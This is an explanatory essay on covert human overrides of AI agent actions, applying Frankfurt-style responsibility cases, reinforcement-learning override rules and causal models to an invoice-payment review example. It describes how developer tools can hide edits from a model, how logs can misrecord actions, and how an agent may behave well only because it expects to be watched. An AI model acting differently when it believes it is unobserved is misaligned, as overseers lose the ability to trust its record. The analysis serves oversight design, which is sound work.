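# Covert Human Overrides of AI Actions: Agency, Credit, Responsibility and Disclosure

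## Covert overrides and Frankfurt's thought experiment

A covert override occurs when an overseer replaces an agent's chosen action without telling the agent. The agent is usually an AI system that acts by calling other software, for example to send messages, edit files or move money. The overseer is usually a person who reviews those actions before they take effect. Since 1969, philosophers have debated a similar figure, a hidden intervener who stands ready to change what someone does. Their debate helps clarify how a covert override affects the agent's choice and the responsibility for the result. Few authors have applied that debate to AI oversight, so most links between the two rest on analogy.

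Suppose an AI agent handles a company's payments, which go out after a short delay unless a human reviewer steps in. An invoice arrives from a known supplier, but the bank account number has changed since last month. The agent chooses "pay". The reviewer suspects fraud and changes "pay" to "hold", and nobody tells the agent. The proposed action is the one the agent selected, "pay", and the executed action is the one that took effect, "hold". The setting is ordinary. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for software developers, lists payments among the high-stakes operations that need oversight.

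### Overrides, vetoes, refusals and shutdowns

The invoice could go unpaid in other ways. In an open veto, the reviewer blocks the payment and the agent learns of it. In a refusal, the agent declines to pay, so the proposed and executed actions match. In a shutdown, the overseer halts the agent and does not replace its action with another. The agent keeps working without notice that the executed action differs from the one it chose only after a covert override.

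The EU's AI Act separates some of these. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems as they stood on 27 July 2026. One point covers the overseer's ability to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and the next covers the ability to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Neither requires anyone to tell the system about the intervention.

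In current software, a single setting can determine whether an override is open or covert. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers a review layer that lets a human reviewer approve an agent's tool call, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer in place of the tool. After an edit, the model by default receives a note saying that a human reviewer replaced its call. If a developer turns the note off, the model receives the result without it.

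Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes similar controls for agents that run on its Claude models. A developer's code can deny a tool call and tell the model why, which amounts to an open veto. It can also change a call's inputs before the tool runs, or replace the tool's output before the model receives it. Anthropic offers these functions for purposes such as cleaning data and redirecting files to a safe directory. The redirect in its example is easy to detect because the tool's result includes the new location, but a developer could hide it by also changing the output.

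All of this is oversight of single actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that such oversight is not enough for agents that take long streams of small steps, because constant intervention defeats the autonomy that made the agent worth deploying. They want the overseer to set rules, values and escalation conditions beforehand. A human still has to step in when an escalation condition is met, and someone must then decide whether to tell the agent about any change to its action.

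### Black and Jones

The hidden intervener comes from *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, a short paper by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969). Frankfurt set out to refute what he called the principle of alternate possibilities, the claim that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Almost nobody doubted it then, and some philosophers thought it was true a priori, or knowable without any evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) explains, if earlier causes fix everything people do, so that nobody ever has an alternative, the principle implies that nobody is responsible for anything.

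Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and Jones goes ahead. Whether the threat excuses him depends on what moved him. In one version, Jones is so stubborn that no threat could sway him, so he could still have done otherwise and remains responsible. In a second, he panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts only from fear. He may be fully responsible for the decision, but hardly for the act. In a third, he would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision. He seems both responsible and unable to do otherwise, as a counterexample to the principle that responsibility requires alternatives must be. A critic can answer that, strictly speaking, he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Frankfurt changes the example to avoid this objection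 rather than assess its force.

In the new version, Black wants Jones to do something but would rather keep that hidden. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will make sure that Jones decides to do what Black wants, and then does it. The paper deliberately leaves the method open. Black might use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain, and readers with their own theory of "could have done otherwise" may choose any method that, on their theory, would leave Jones unable to do otherwise.

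Black also has to know what Jones is about to decide early enough to intervene. In one footnote, he can tell because Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to decide on one option and never when he was about to decide on the other. The twitch is a prior sign, an early indication of the coming choice that the intervener uses to decide whether to step in. Another footnote says that a machine could take Black's place, or even natural forces with no design behind them.

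Black does nothing, because Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and does it. Although Jones had no alternative, Frankfurt finds it clear that he bears "precisely the same moral responsibility" as he would have borne without Black in the background. If Black had been absent, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Black's presence made it impossible for Jones to do otherwise but does nothing to explain what he did, and a fact that explains nothing about an action deserves no weight in judging the person who performed it. When we accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse, we assume that the speaker is telling us why he acted, and Jones could not honestly give that as his reason.

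Under Frankfurt's narrower replacement principle, people are not responsible for an action if they did it only because they had no alternative. A man who acted partly because he had no choice but also because he really wanted to may still be responsible. Critics have since disputed whether Black closes off every alternative, but the case remains the standard challenge to the older principle.

Readers can mistake Frankfurt's paper for a defence of the principle because it contains the classic statement of it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) quotes the principle as Frankfurt's own definition of responsibility, though he stated it in order to reject it. This error does not affect Jiang and Naumov's results about group decisions, but it matters to anyone applying Frankfurt's argument to AI. On their test, an agent is responsible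 for an outcome only if it had some action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Jones had no such action, since Black would have defeated any attempt, so the test implies that Jones is not responsible, whereas Frankfurt concluded that he is.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) is one of the few works on AI to discuss a Frankfurt case directly. In its version, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have handed him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. Black's plan ensures that Smith dies, but not that Jones poisons him. The paper claims that a causal model of such a case has no puzzling structure, whatever moral intuitions the case prompts.

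Two variants in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy help show how far the analogy with oversight goes. The 1969 paper never states outright that Jones is ignorant of Black. A later version by the philosopher John Martin Fischer is much closer to a covert scheme. In it, Black is a neurosurgeon who has put a device in Jones's brain without his knowledge, and a computer monitors Jones for any inclination to vote for the wrong candidate.

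The other variant is an earlier one from John Locke. A man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see and gladly stays, unaware that he could not leave. The encyclopedia distinguishes his staying, which he could not avoid, from his decision to stay, which he could. Black would control both the decision and the act. The payments reviewer is more like the lock, because she leaves the agent's choice of "pay" unchanged and changes only what happens as a result. An argument about an intervener who controls decisions may therefore not fully apply to one who controls only actions.

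### Standing by, stepping in, and changing the record

The payments example can run in three ways, and treating them as one causes much confusion. The last two differ in what the company records as the action taken and later shows to the agent or its training process.

| Situation | Proposed action | What the reviewer does | Executed action | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby intervener | Hold | Watches, and would have changed "pay" to "hold" | Hold | "Hold", correctly shown as the agent's choice |
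| Acting intervener | Pay | Changes "pay" to "hold" and does not tell the agent | Hold | Accurate: the agent proposed "pay", the reviewer substituted "hold" |
| Acting intervener, altered record | Pay | Changes "pay" to "hold" and hides the change | Hold | "Hold", falsely shown as the agent's choice |

In each case, the supplier sees that no money arrives. But Frankfurt's argument applies only when the intervener stays on standby, because it depends on Black playing no part in what happens. A reviewer who changes "pay" to "hold" plays a large part.

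*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a recent classification of human roles in AI systems, puts the border in the same place. It compares a human to a gate if the system needs her approval, and to a switch if the system otherwise runs by itself but she can redirect it. The payments reviewer is a switch. While she watches and lets an output pass, she makes no causal difference to it, though her watching still matters because she would have stopped a bad one. Once she intervenes, she becomes causally necessary for the outcome. Baum and Laux are writing about the design and regulation of AI, but their watchful overseer is in nearly the same position as Black when he does nothing.

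Most worries about covert oversight of AI concern cases where the reviewer overrides the agent. If an agent chooses to pay an invoice and a reviewer secretly holds it, people want to know who is responsible for the hold and what the system learns from a result that its own choice did not produce. Neither question arises when the reviewer could intervene but does not.

A record can be altered without any plan to deceive. LangChain warns developers not to use the "respond" option to deny an action that has effects in the world, because the software treats the reviewer's message as a successful result from the tool. If a reviewer stopped a payment that way, the agent's record would show that the payment succeeded, even though the supplier received nothing. In the table, the false entry is instead that the agent chose to hold. Either false entry can mislead people or systems that later learn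 from the log.

### The override rule

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions, has exact terms for these distinctions. A state is the situation as represented in the model, which here consists of the amount, the supplier and the changed account number. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number that scores a step. An action value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

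Suppose paying a legitimate invoice has a reward of 1, paying a fraudulent one has a reward of −100, and one in twenty invoices like this is fraudulent. If later rewards don't count, the action value of "pay" is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100, or −4.05. If holding an invoice has a reward of −0.2 because of the delay, "hold" has an action value of −0.2 and is the better choice.

In the standard model the agent's policy settles what happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption and add a function, here called the override rule:

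P_A(a | policy, state)

This is the probability that action *a* is executed, given the agent's policy and the state. Without interference, it equals the probability the policy gives to *a*. Suppose the payments agent's policy gives "pay" a probability of 0.7 and "hold" 0.3. If the reviewer changes every "pay" to "hold", then P_A(hold | policy, state) is 1 and P_A(pay | policy, state) is 0. If she misses one "pay" in ten, these probabilities are 0.93 and 0.07.

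In this notation, Black's guarantee is P_A(hold | policy, state) = 1 for every policy the agent might have, so the invoice stays on hold whatever the agent is disposed to choose. This probability is 1 whether the reviewer intervenes or merely stands by. With the policy above and a reviewer who misses nothing, the agent chose "hold" for about three in ten of the held invoices, and the reviewer imposed it on the rest. To tell which happened in a given case, one needs to know the proposed action as well as the executed one.

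The rule depends on the agent's whole policy, not just the action it has selected, so it can represent overseers who look ahead. Langlois and Everitt mention a supervisor who tries to interpret the inner workings of a neural network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. In one of their experiments, a supervisor first runs the agent's policy in a simulation and, if the agent exploits a flaw in the task there, replaces its real action with "abort". The simulated misstep plays the same role as Jones's twitch. The rule also applies whoever or whatever changes the action, including a human overseer or a robot's damaged motor, much as Frankfurt allowed natural forces to stand in for Black.

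However, the rule P_A determines only what takes effect in the world, not what anyone records afterwards. In Langlois and Everitt's versions of standard learning algorithms, the learner observes the executed action, "hold". Another system might store the proposed action, "pay", with the consequences of holding, and the two systems could learn quite different things from the same invoice.

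## When the overseer stands ready but never steps in

Suppose the payments agent chooses "hold" on the suspicious invoice. The reviewer was ready to change "pay" to "hold", so she does nothing. The company might credit the agent with good judgement, but a sceptic could answer that the agent deserves no credit because the money would have stayed where it was whatever the agent chose. On Frankfurt's view, the choice is as much the agent's own as it would have been with no reviewer, because she did nothing to bring it about. His critics doubt that an intervener can do nothing and still take away every alternative. Much of the dispute is about what would trigger the intervener to act, when that trigger appears, and what she would do next.

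### The trigger, step by step

Fischer (2012), in *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence*, sets out the timing in an update of his voting example. Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and has a hidden chip that can make him do so. At T1, Jones involuntarily raises his left eyebrow if he is going to choose Obama, or his right if he is going to choose Romney. He chooses at T2 and votes at T3. If he raised his right eyebrow, the chip would stimulate his brain so that he chose Obama at T2 and then voted for him. In fact he raises his left eyebrow, the chip stays idle, and he chooses Obama on his own.

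Black acts here on a sign that comes before the choice, whereas other interveners wait until the choice or the act has begun. Vihvelin (2000), in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, thinks the debate had overlooked this difference. The lock on Locke's door is an intervener of the second kind, since it doesn't stop the man until he tries to leave. Vihvelin argues that however fast such an intervener reacts, it is still up to the person whether to begin the choice or act it would block. Jones may be unable to vote for Romney, but he can begin to choose him, and that may be why he is responsible. He still has freedom of will, though he has lost freedom of action. If any intervener can take away freedom of will, it must be one who acts on a prior sign, before the choice begins.

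### The dilemma defence

In the 1980s and 1990s, Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet each raised a problem about prior signs. They defended the principle of alternate possibilities by asking how tightly the sign is tied to the choice, an argument philosophers call the dilemma defence.

Suppose Jones's raised left eyebrow guarantees that he will choose Obama. Then something earlier has already settled his choice, so the example assumes determinism, at least at this point. Frankfurt's main opponents are incompatibilists, who think that nobody is responsible for a choice that earlier causes make inevitable. They have no reason to agree that Jones is responsible in this case, and a defender of Frankfurt who asserts that he is assumes the point in dispute. If the eyebrow is only a good indication of his choice, Jones can raise it, put Black at ease, and still choose Romney. He then had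 a real alternative, so the example no longer shows that someone can be responsible without one.

*Ginet's Argument Against Frankfurt Cases* reconstructs Ginet's own version, which concerns a sign that makes the act unavoidable. Ginet concludes that Jones is not responsible unless he could have prevented the sign, knew how to prevent it, and knew that he could not avoid the act once the sign had appeared. If Jones meets all three conditions, he had a way of avoiding the act and knew it. People in Frankfurt's examples usually don't know that a twitch or an eyebrow matters, so they would fail at least one of these conditions.

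Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, accepts the deterministic version and argues in two steps. He first concludes only that if Jones is not responsible, this is not because he lacked an alternative. He then argues that determinism poses no separate threat. The first step rests on Frankfurt's point that Black's readiness to act does not help to explain Jones's vote. Fischer turns this into what he calls the Irrelevance Principle, which holds that facts that do not help to explain what someone did have no bearing on whether they are responsible for it.

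The philosopher Randolph Clarke objects to the move from Black to determinism. In the usual example, Black's chip guarantees Jones's vote while Jones's own reasons produce it, but in a deterministic world the same earlier causes do both. Fischer replies that determinism is a property of the explanation, not one of its parts. He grants that whatever rules out a vote for Romney is arguably part of the explanation of the vote for Obama, but he insists that this removes responsibility only if the explanation also contains something that undermines responsibility in itself. Fischer acknowledges that an incompatibilist will say determinism undermines responsibility in this way. His reply therefore leaves open whether Jones is responsible in a deterministic world, though it makes it hard to argue that Black is the reason if Jones isn't.

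### Examples without a telltale sign

Other defenders of Frankfurt try to keep the choice undetermined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Derk Pereboom's example of Joe, who is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. Only a strong moral reason could make Joe change his mind. Nothing settles in advance whether such a reason will occur to him, and if one does, he may still cheat. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would detect the reason and make him choose to cheat. No such reason occurs to Joe, and he cheats while the device stays idle. The device responds to a step Joe must take before he can choose honesty, rather than to a sign that he will cheat.

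A critic can ask whether the absence of a moral reason guaranteed that Joe would cheat, which would bring determinism back in. But a reason could have occurred to him at any moment up to the choice, so its absence up to any one of those moments did not settle whether he would cheat. *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples* points out that a choice can be undetermined at each moment before it even if all those moments together determine it. According to the paper, Kane's argument defeats prior-sign examples only if even all the earlier moments together do not determine the choice.

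David Hunt removes the watcher. In his example, something has blocked every neural pathway that could have led Jones to a different decision, but Jones's thinking never reaches the blocked pathways. Alfred Mele and David Robb use a backup process, which Ginet and Palmer (2010) describe in *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case*. The process runs alongside Jones's own deliberation and would have caused the same decision at the same moment if he had not made it on his own. Neither example needs a prior sign. But critics see little difference between blocking every decision except one and determining which decision Jones makes. The same worry applies to Mele and Robb's example, because their process has also disabled every other decision.

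Widerker, who helped to devise the dilemma, later came to think that an example of this sort succeeds. In his version, Jones has promised to visit his uncle in hospital before a critical operation. On the way he meets Mary, an old flame who is in town for only a few hours. While he deliberates, a change in his brain makes it impossible for him to decide to keep the promise. He doesn't notice the change, and it doesn't affect his deliberation. He decides on his own to spend the afternoon with Mary. Lockie (2014) replies in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases* that Jones could still have deliberated towards visiting his uncle until the change stopped him. If he had, nobody could have blamed him for getting no further.

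### Flickers of freedom

The alternative Lockie finds is small. Fischer calls such remnants "flickers of freedom". The eyebrow is the plainest case, because Jones could have raised the right one. Margery Naylor proposed a more promising alternative. Jones could not avoid voting as Black wished, but he could avoid doing so on his own. If Black had stepped in, the vote would not have been Jones's doing in the same way.

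Fischer accepts that flickers exist but denies that they can ground responsibility. He argues that anyone who thinks responsibility depends on alternatives should want "robust" ones, which must at least involve voluntary behaviour. An involuntary eyebrow movement fails that test, and he thinks the alternative in which the chip takes over fails it too, because there Jones does nothing and something merely happens to him. Some defenders of the principle reply that the alternative need not be an action, because its purpose is to show that nothing had determined what Jones did. Others count it as an action in a broad sense, since Jones would have refrained from making the particular choice he made.

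Lockie's own reply depends on how one describes the case. Suppose a hidden neuroscientist would have made an assassin's finger pull the trigger if the assassin had not been going to shoot. The victim dies either way, but the assassin commits murder only if she shoots without the neuroscientist's intervention. That difference is large when we ask whose conduct it was, however small the physical sign that separates the two histories.

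Vihvelin goes further and argues that even an intervener with perfect foresight removes no alternatives. Suppose you bet on tails against someone whose friend Black foresees each morning how that evening's coin toss would land. If it would land tails, he fixes the coin to land heads; otherwise he does nothing. You will never win. But on days when Black does nothing, the coin is fair and has a 50% chance of tails, so it could have landed tails even though it didn't. On her view, Jones's choice is like a toss that Black left alone.

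The argument remains unsettled. Fischer concedes that his side has not produced an example in which literally no alternative remains and the agent still seems responsible, and he reports that some journals have decided to publish no more articles on these cases. But both camps hold the agent responsible when the intervener stays idle, and that agreement matters for oversight. Vihvelin thinks Frankfurt's argument is a bad one, but she also thinks it would be absurd to excuse John Wilkes Booth for killing Lincoln because someone had been waiting to force him to do it. She holds Booth responsible because he could have chosen otherwise, while Fischer, who calls his account an "actual-sequence" view, holds him responsible because of how he actually came to act. A third explanation is that Jones keeps his general ability to choose another candidate while the device is idle, just as someone stranded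 in the wilderness without a car keeps the skill of driving. *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* disputes the assumption that idle interveners never affect what an agent is able to do, but on any of the three explanations an idle Black does not excuse Jones's choice.

Responsibility for outcomes and omissions is harder to judge. In *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, Fischer (2012) discusses John, who sees a child struggling in the sea and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. John seems responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child, even though the sharks play no part in explaining what he did. This is why Fischer limits his principle to whether someone is responsible "at all", and leaves out how much and for what. A standby reviewer can have the same effect as the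 sharks. If the payments agent carelessly holds a legitimate invoice that the reviewer would have held anyway, the agent is still responsible for the careless choice, but it is much less clear that it is responsible for the supplier not being paid.

### An intervener who could change his mind

These arguments all treat Black as completely dependable. In *A Fundamental Failure of Frankfurt's Agentic Counterfactual Intervention*, de la Torre Dwyer argues that the classic example fails because of this assumption. He illustrates the point with finite state machines, models with a limited number of states and set rules for moving between them. A turnstile is a simple example, since a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. For Jones to have no alternative, Black has to work the same way, with one sign always making him intervene and the other always making him wait.

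But the story presents Black as an agent. The philosophers it is meant to persuade think that responsible agents need real alternatives, and Black has none if he can only follow his rule. If he does have alternatives, he may see the wrong eyebrow go up and still let Jones vote as he likes. Jones could then vote for Romney, so he had an alternative from the start.

The objection works best against stories with a person in Black's role. In a later example, Frankfurt replaced the person with a hidden addiction, which cannot decide against intervening. A man takes a drug for pleasure, unaware that he is addicted and that the addiction would have driven him to take it if he had not chosen to. In oversight, the objection applies more to a human reviewer than to an automatic filter. A filter that changes every "pay" to a changed account into "hold" makes the hold inevitable. A reviewer with discretion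 makes it likely but not inevitable, because she may decide that the new account looks genuine, or may be away.

### Fixed seeds and late checks

These philosophers were writing about people, so applying their arguments to AI agents requires inference. Software changes the dilemma because it can be deterministic, and anyone can check that it is. A language model uses its weights, the numbers set by training, to turn an input into probabilities for what to write next. The program then picks among the options with a random-number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, or seed. If the weights, input, seed and order of arithmetic are the same, the agent will make the same choice every time. An overseer could run a copy of the payments agent a minute early and learn for certain what the original would choose.

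This is the perfect sign that, according to the critics, Black cannot have when a human choice is undetermined. The agent can't show the sign for "hold" and then choose "pay". The dilemma's remaining objection is that a determined agent is not responsible. An incompatibilist will say this of any deterministic program, supervised or not, so her objection gives no reason to treat "hold" as less the agent's own choice when an idle reviewer is watching. However, the sign becomes fallible again if the seed comes from an unpredictable physical source or the agent reads a web page that changes between the two runs, because the copy may then choose differently.

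Most oversight of AI agents does not need a prior sign of what the agent will choose. Developer tools that let a reviewer edit or block a tool call do so after the model has produced the call, when the agent has already made its choice. The table compares such a reviewer with two overseers who act on earlier evidence.

| Overseer | What triggers her | What she would change | Effect on the agent's choice |
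|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of tool calls | The agent has chosen "pay" | The executed action | None |
| Supervisor who runs a copy first | The copy chooses "pay" | The executed action | None |
| Overseer with a device like Black's | An internal sign that "pay" is coming | The choice itself | She would make the agent choose "hold" |

Only the device strictly matches Frankfurt's example. To build one, an overseer would have to read the network's internal activity and alter it before the model settled on an action. The other two would block only the action itself, like the lock on Locke's door. A tool-call reviewer would stop the agent from getting the invoice paid, but would not stop it from choosing "pay". If the agent could have made that choice, a defender of the principle of alternate possibilities can credit it with choosing "hold".

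An ordinary example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has much the same structure. Sally, a learner driver, steers right in a car with dual controls. If she had started to steer any other way, the instructor would have steered it right himself. She could not have made the car go left, but she could have tried.

### Why the overseer has to be hidden

A learner driver normally knows that the instructor has a second set of controls. This makes her good steering harder to interpret, since she may be careful only because he is watching. In Frankfurt's examples, by contrast, the agent does not know about the factors that would have stopped him. Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) includes this ignorance in its summary of the examples' general form.

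The secrecy matters because an overseer can influence conduct without ever intervening. If Jones knew about the chip, he might choose Obama just to avoid having his brain stimulated. Black would still do nothing, but his presence would help explain the vote, so Frankfurt's argument would not apply. The argument could still apply if Jones knew about Black and didn't care, like the man too stubborn for any threat to move him, but an observer would have to find out whether Jones cared. When Jones knows nothing about Black, fear of Black cannot be his motive.

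The same holds for the payments agent. If its instructions mention a reviewer, it may choose "hold" because it expects her to reject "pay". It may also carelessly choose "pay" on doubtful invoices because it expects her to catch the bad ones. Neither pattern would show how it behaves when it believes nobody will check. Hiding the reviewer removes both influences.

An agent that doesn't know about a hidden reviewer can still be influenced by the expectation of being watched. It may behave well because it expects someone to check its work, for instance because the text it learned from is full of audits and approvals. The absence of fear also doesn't establish good judgement, since the agent might hold an invoice because it mistook a formatting error for a missing field.

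### Reading a clean record

After some months with a silent reviewer, the company may want to let the agent work alone. If the reviewer misses nothing and the log contains only executed actions, every suspicious invoice in it will be on hold whatever the agent's policy, so the log is no evidence that the agent is careful.

A log showing that she never had to step in is much more useful, because it means that the agent proposed "hold" every time. An agent whose policy gives "pay" a probability of 0.7 would propose "hold" on ten such invoices in a row with probability 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million, so ten invoices are enough to rule out that policy. Rare failures are much harder to rule out. An agent that chooses "pay" on one suspicious invoice in a hundred has a 37% chance of never choosing it in a hundred such invoices, and about a 5% chance in three hundred.

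These figures assume a fresh random draw for each invoice. Replaying one invoice a hundred times with the same seed repeats a single draw, so it adds no information. A deterministic run that ends in "hold" also does not show that the policy strongly favours "hold", because the same policy might have produced "pay" with another seed.

The useful figure for judging the agent is the share of all suspicious invoices on which the reviewer stepped in. The invoices she left alone are misleading on their own, because a perfect reviewer does nothing only when the agent chooses "hold". An agent that chooses "pay" on seven in ten suspicious invoices will therefore still have a spotless record on the rest. Similarly, in Vihvelin's story, every toss that Black leaves alone comes up heads, even though the coin is fair on each of them.

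If the reviewer sometimes misses a "pay", her silence is weaker evidence, because she may have overlooked a mistake. But the executed actions become evidence about the agent's policy, which they would not be with a perfect reviewer. If she misses one "pay" in ten, the agent that favours "pay" has about a 3% chance of ending up with fifty holds in a row, so a log of fifty holds counts against that policy.

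If the reviewer never stepped in and the agent did not know about her, Frankfurt's reasoning implies that the agent would have made the same choices without her. Whether it will choose equally well in future depends on how it responds to situations that the record may not contain. For example, every suspicious invoice so far might have involved a changed account number, and the agent might miss a forged letterhead. Or the agent might hold every invoice, which would give it a perfect record on suspicious ones. The company could test for these problems by checking what the agent did with invoices it should have paid, and by sending it test invoices with other signs of fraud.

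## When the overseer replaces the action

Now suppose the payments agent chooses "pay" on the suspicious invoice and the reviewer changes it to "hold". Frankfurt's argument no longer applies, because the reviewer stopped the payment. But the agent still chose to pay an account it should have questioned, and it sent the call that would have moved the money. To work out what the agent might be responsible for, we need to separate its decision, its attempt to carry out that decision, and the action that followed.

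### Decision, attempt and deed

The three usually match, so nobody needs to tell them apart. They did not match for the man in Frankfurt's paper who panicked at a threat. He might be responsible for his earlier decision, but hardly for the act.

When Black steps in, he replaces Jones's choice as well as his action. In Fischer's voting example, Jones raises his right eyebrow, a sign that he is about to choose Romney, and the chip makes him choose Obama and then vote for him. Philosophers usually excuse Jones for that vote, since he cast it only because he could not do otherwise. The same excuse covers his choice, which the chip also produced. Because Black acts on the earlier sign, Jones never chooses Romney. At most, he may be responsible for the thinking that was leading him to that choice.

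The payments reviewer steps in later, after the agent has decided to pay and tried to do so. If the agent can be responsible for anything, it is responsible for that decision and attempt, but the reviewer is responsible for the hold. The agent therefore gets no credit for the hold if the invoice proves fraudulent, and no blame for the late payment if the invoice is genuine.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* gives an example with the same split. Two assassins fire at a victim. The faster one's bullet kills him, and he collapses, so the other bullet misses. The slower assassin did not cause the death and is not responsible for it, but was still blameworthy for firing.

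### Guidance control

Jones seems responsible when the chip stays idle and not when it fires, even though he had no alternative in either case. Fischer and his co-author Mark Ravizza explain the difference by distinguishing guidance control from regulative control, which Fischer (1997) illustrates with a car in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*. A driver who steers right, and could have steered left, has both. Sally, a learner, also steers right, but her instructor would have done so if she had not. She has guidance control because she guides the car, but she lacks regulative control, the power to make it go somewhere else. Fischer thinks responsibility requires only guidance control.

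As a first approximation, Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, define guidance control as acting from one's own reasons-responsive mechanism. This means that the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, must respond to reasons and belong to the agent.

To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, one keeps the mechanism that actually operated, changes the reasons, and asks what the agent would do. Fischer describes three standards:

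- Under weak responsiveness, there is at least one possible situation in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.
- Under strong responsiveness, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it.
- Under moderate responsiveness, the agent must recognise reasons in a minimally coherent pattern, but need act on them in only one possible situation.

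Fischer adopts the moderate standard, which allows weak-willed people to be responsible for giving in. If the chip stays idle, it doesn't affect the test, because it isn't part of the mechanism that produced the vote. If the chip fires, it is the mechanism, and it would produce a vote for Obama however good Jones's reasons for voting otherwise.

Ownership depends on a person's history and on how they see themselves. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, argues that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. During their moral education, they come to believe that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or resent them for those choices. Jones has taken responsibility for his ordinary deliberation, but not for a chip he doesn't know about.

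Fischer is writing about people, but the first condition applies fairly easily to an AI agent. The company could show the payments agent invoices with verified account changes, forged letterheads or a supplier's written confirmation, and check whether the actions it proposes, rather than the ones executed, change in a sensible pattern. Ownership is harder to establish. Even if the agent believes its choices affect what happens, it may have no view about whether anyone can fairly blame it. And with a perfect covert reviewer, its belief that its choices affect what happens is false for every suspicious invoice.

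### Sharks, gunmen and a forgetful babysitter

Fischer adds a second stage for the consequences of an action. The outcome must also be sensitive to what the person did, so that a different movement would have led to a different result. When checking this, he ignores "triggering events", which are backup causes that never occurred but would have led to the same result by another chain.

Fischer uses the two stages to explain why John, who walks past the drowning child, is responsible for not trying to save her but not for failing to save her. John's failure to jump in passes the first stage, because he would have jumped in if he had had a different reason to. It fails the second, because the sharks would have stopped him from saving her. Fischer reaches the same verdict about a good omission. A small-time thug decides not to rob an elderly driver, unaware that five Mafia gunmen are guarding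 the car and would have shot him. The thug may deserve credit for his decision, but not for the fact that he did not rob the driver.

These examples suggest that people are responsible for not doing something only if they could have done it. An example from Randolph Clarke suggests otherwise. Sam promises to babysit and forgets. A scientist monitoring his thoughts would have intervened if Sam had been about to remember, but never had to. Sam could not have turned up, yet he seems responsible for not turning up. Clarke and Alison McIntyre explain the contrast by saying that Sam, unlike John, would have succeeded if he had decided to act and tried.

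Their test has the odd result that a more invasive form of oversight would leave the agent responsible for more. If the agent chooses "hold" while the reviewer stands by, it is in the thug's position, because an attempt to pay would have failed. It can take credit for its choice but not for the unpaid invoice. If the overseer instead had a device like Black's, which would stop the agent from choosing "pay" at all, the agent would be in Sam's position and could take credit for both.

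*The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* uses such oddities to argue against Frankfurt. If John is not responsible in the original case, the paper argues, he is also not responsible when the sharks are in a pen and would get out only if he went in. And if he is not responsible then, he is not responsible when the obstacle is an overwhelming desire that would have stopped him from trying. But that last case closely resembles one in which Matthew rescues a child and would have felt irresistible guilt if he had considered walking on. If there is no principled difference between the two cases, Matthew is not responsible for the rescue, and Frankfurt's counterexample fails.

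Fischer could answer that releasing the sharks is a triggering event, which his test ignores, while sharks already in the water are part of the actual conditions. But he concedes that the notion of a triggering event has unclear boundaries, and it is hard to see why John's responsibility should depend on whether the sharks have already been released. Cova (2017) replies instead that the argument, which he attributes to Swenson, neglects two basic conditions for responsibility, one concerning performance and the other explanation. He also cites studies in which most people hold the agent responsible in Frankfurt's examples. This dispute is about interveners who stay idle. The reviewer did intervene, by changing "pay" to "hold", so we can conclude without settling the dispute that the agent did not hold the invoice.

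### A model with three variables

A small causal model makes these verdicts easier to check. Let D be 1 if the agent proposes the safe action, "hold", and 0 if it proposes "pay". Let O be 1 if the reviewer overrides the agent, and X be 1 if the money stays put. With a reviewer who misses nothing, the equations are:

O = 1 − D

X = 1 if D = 1 or O = 1, and otherwise X = 0

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses equations of the same form for an example with two children, Suzy and Billy. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy was waiting with his own rock and would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown.

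Under the simplest test of causation, the "but-for" test, something counts as a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose the agent proposes "hold", so D = 1, O = 0 and X = 1. If D were 0 instead, the reviewer would step in, so O would be 1 and X would still be 1. By this test, the agent's good choice did not cause the safe outcome, just as Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break.

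Halpern avoids this result with a definition he developed with Judea Pearl. An event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would have been different if the event had been different and some set of other variables, possibly empty, had kept their actual values.
3. The candidate cause contains nothing superfluous.

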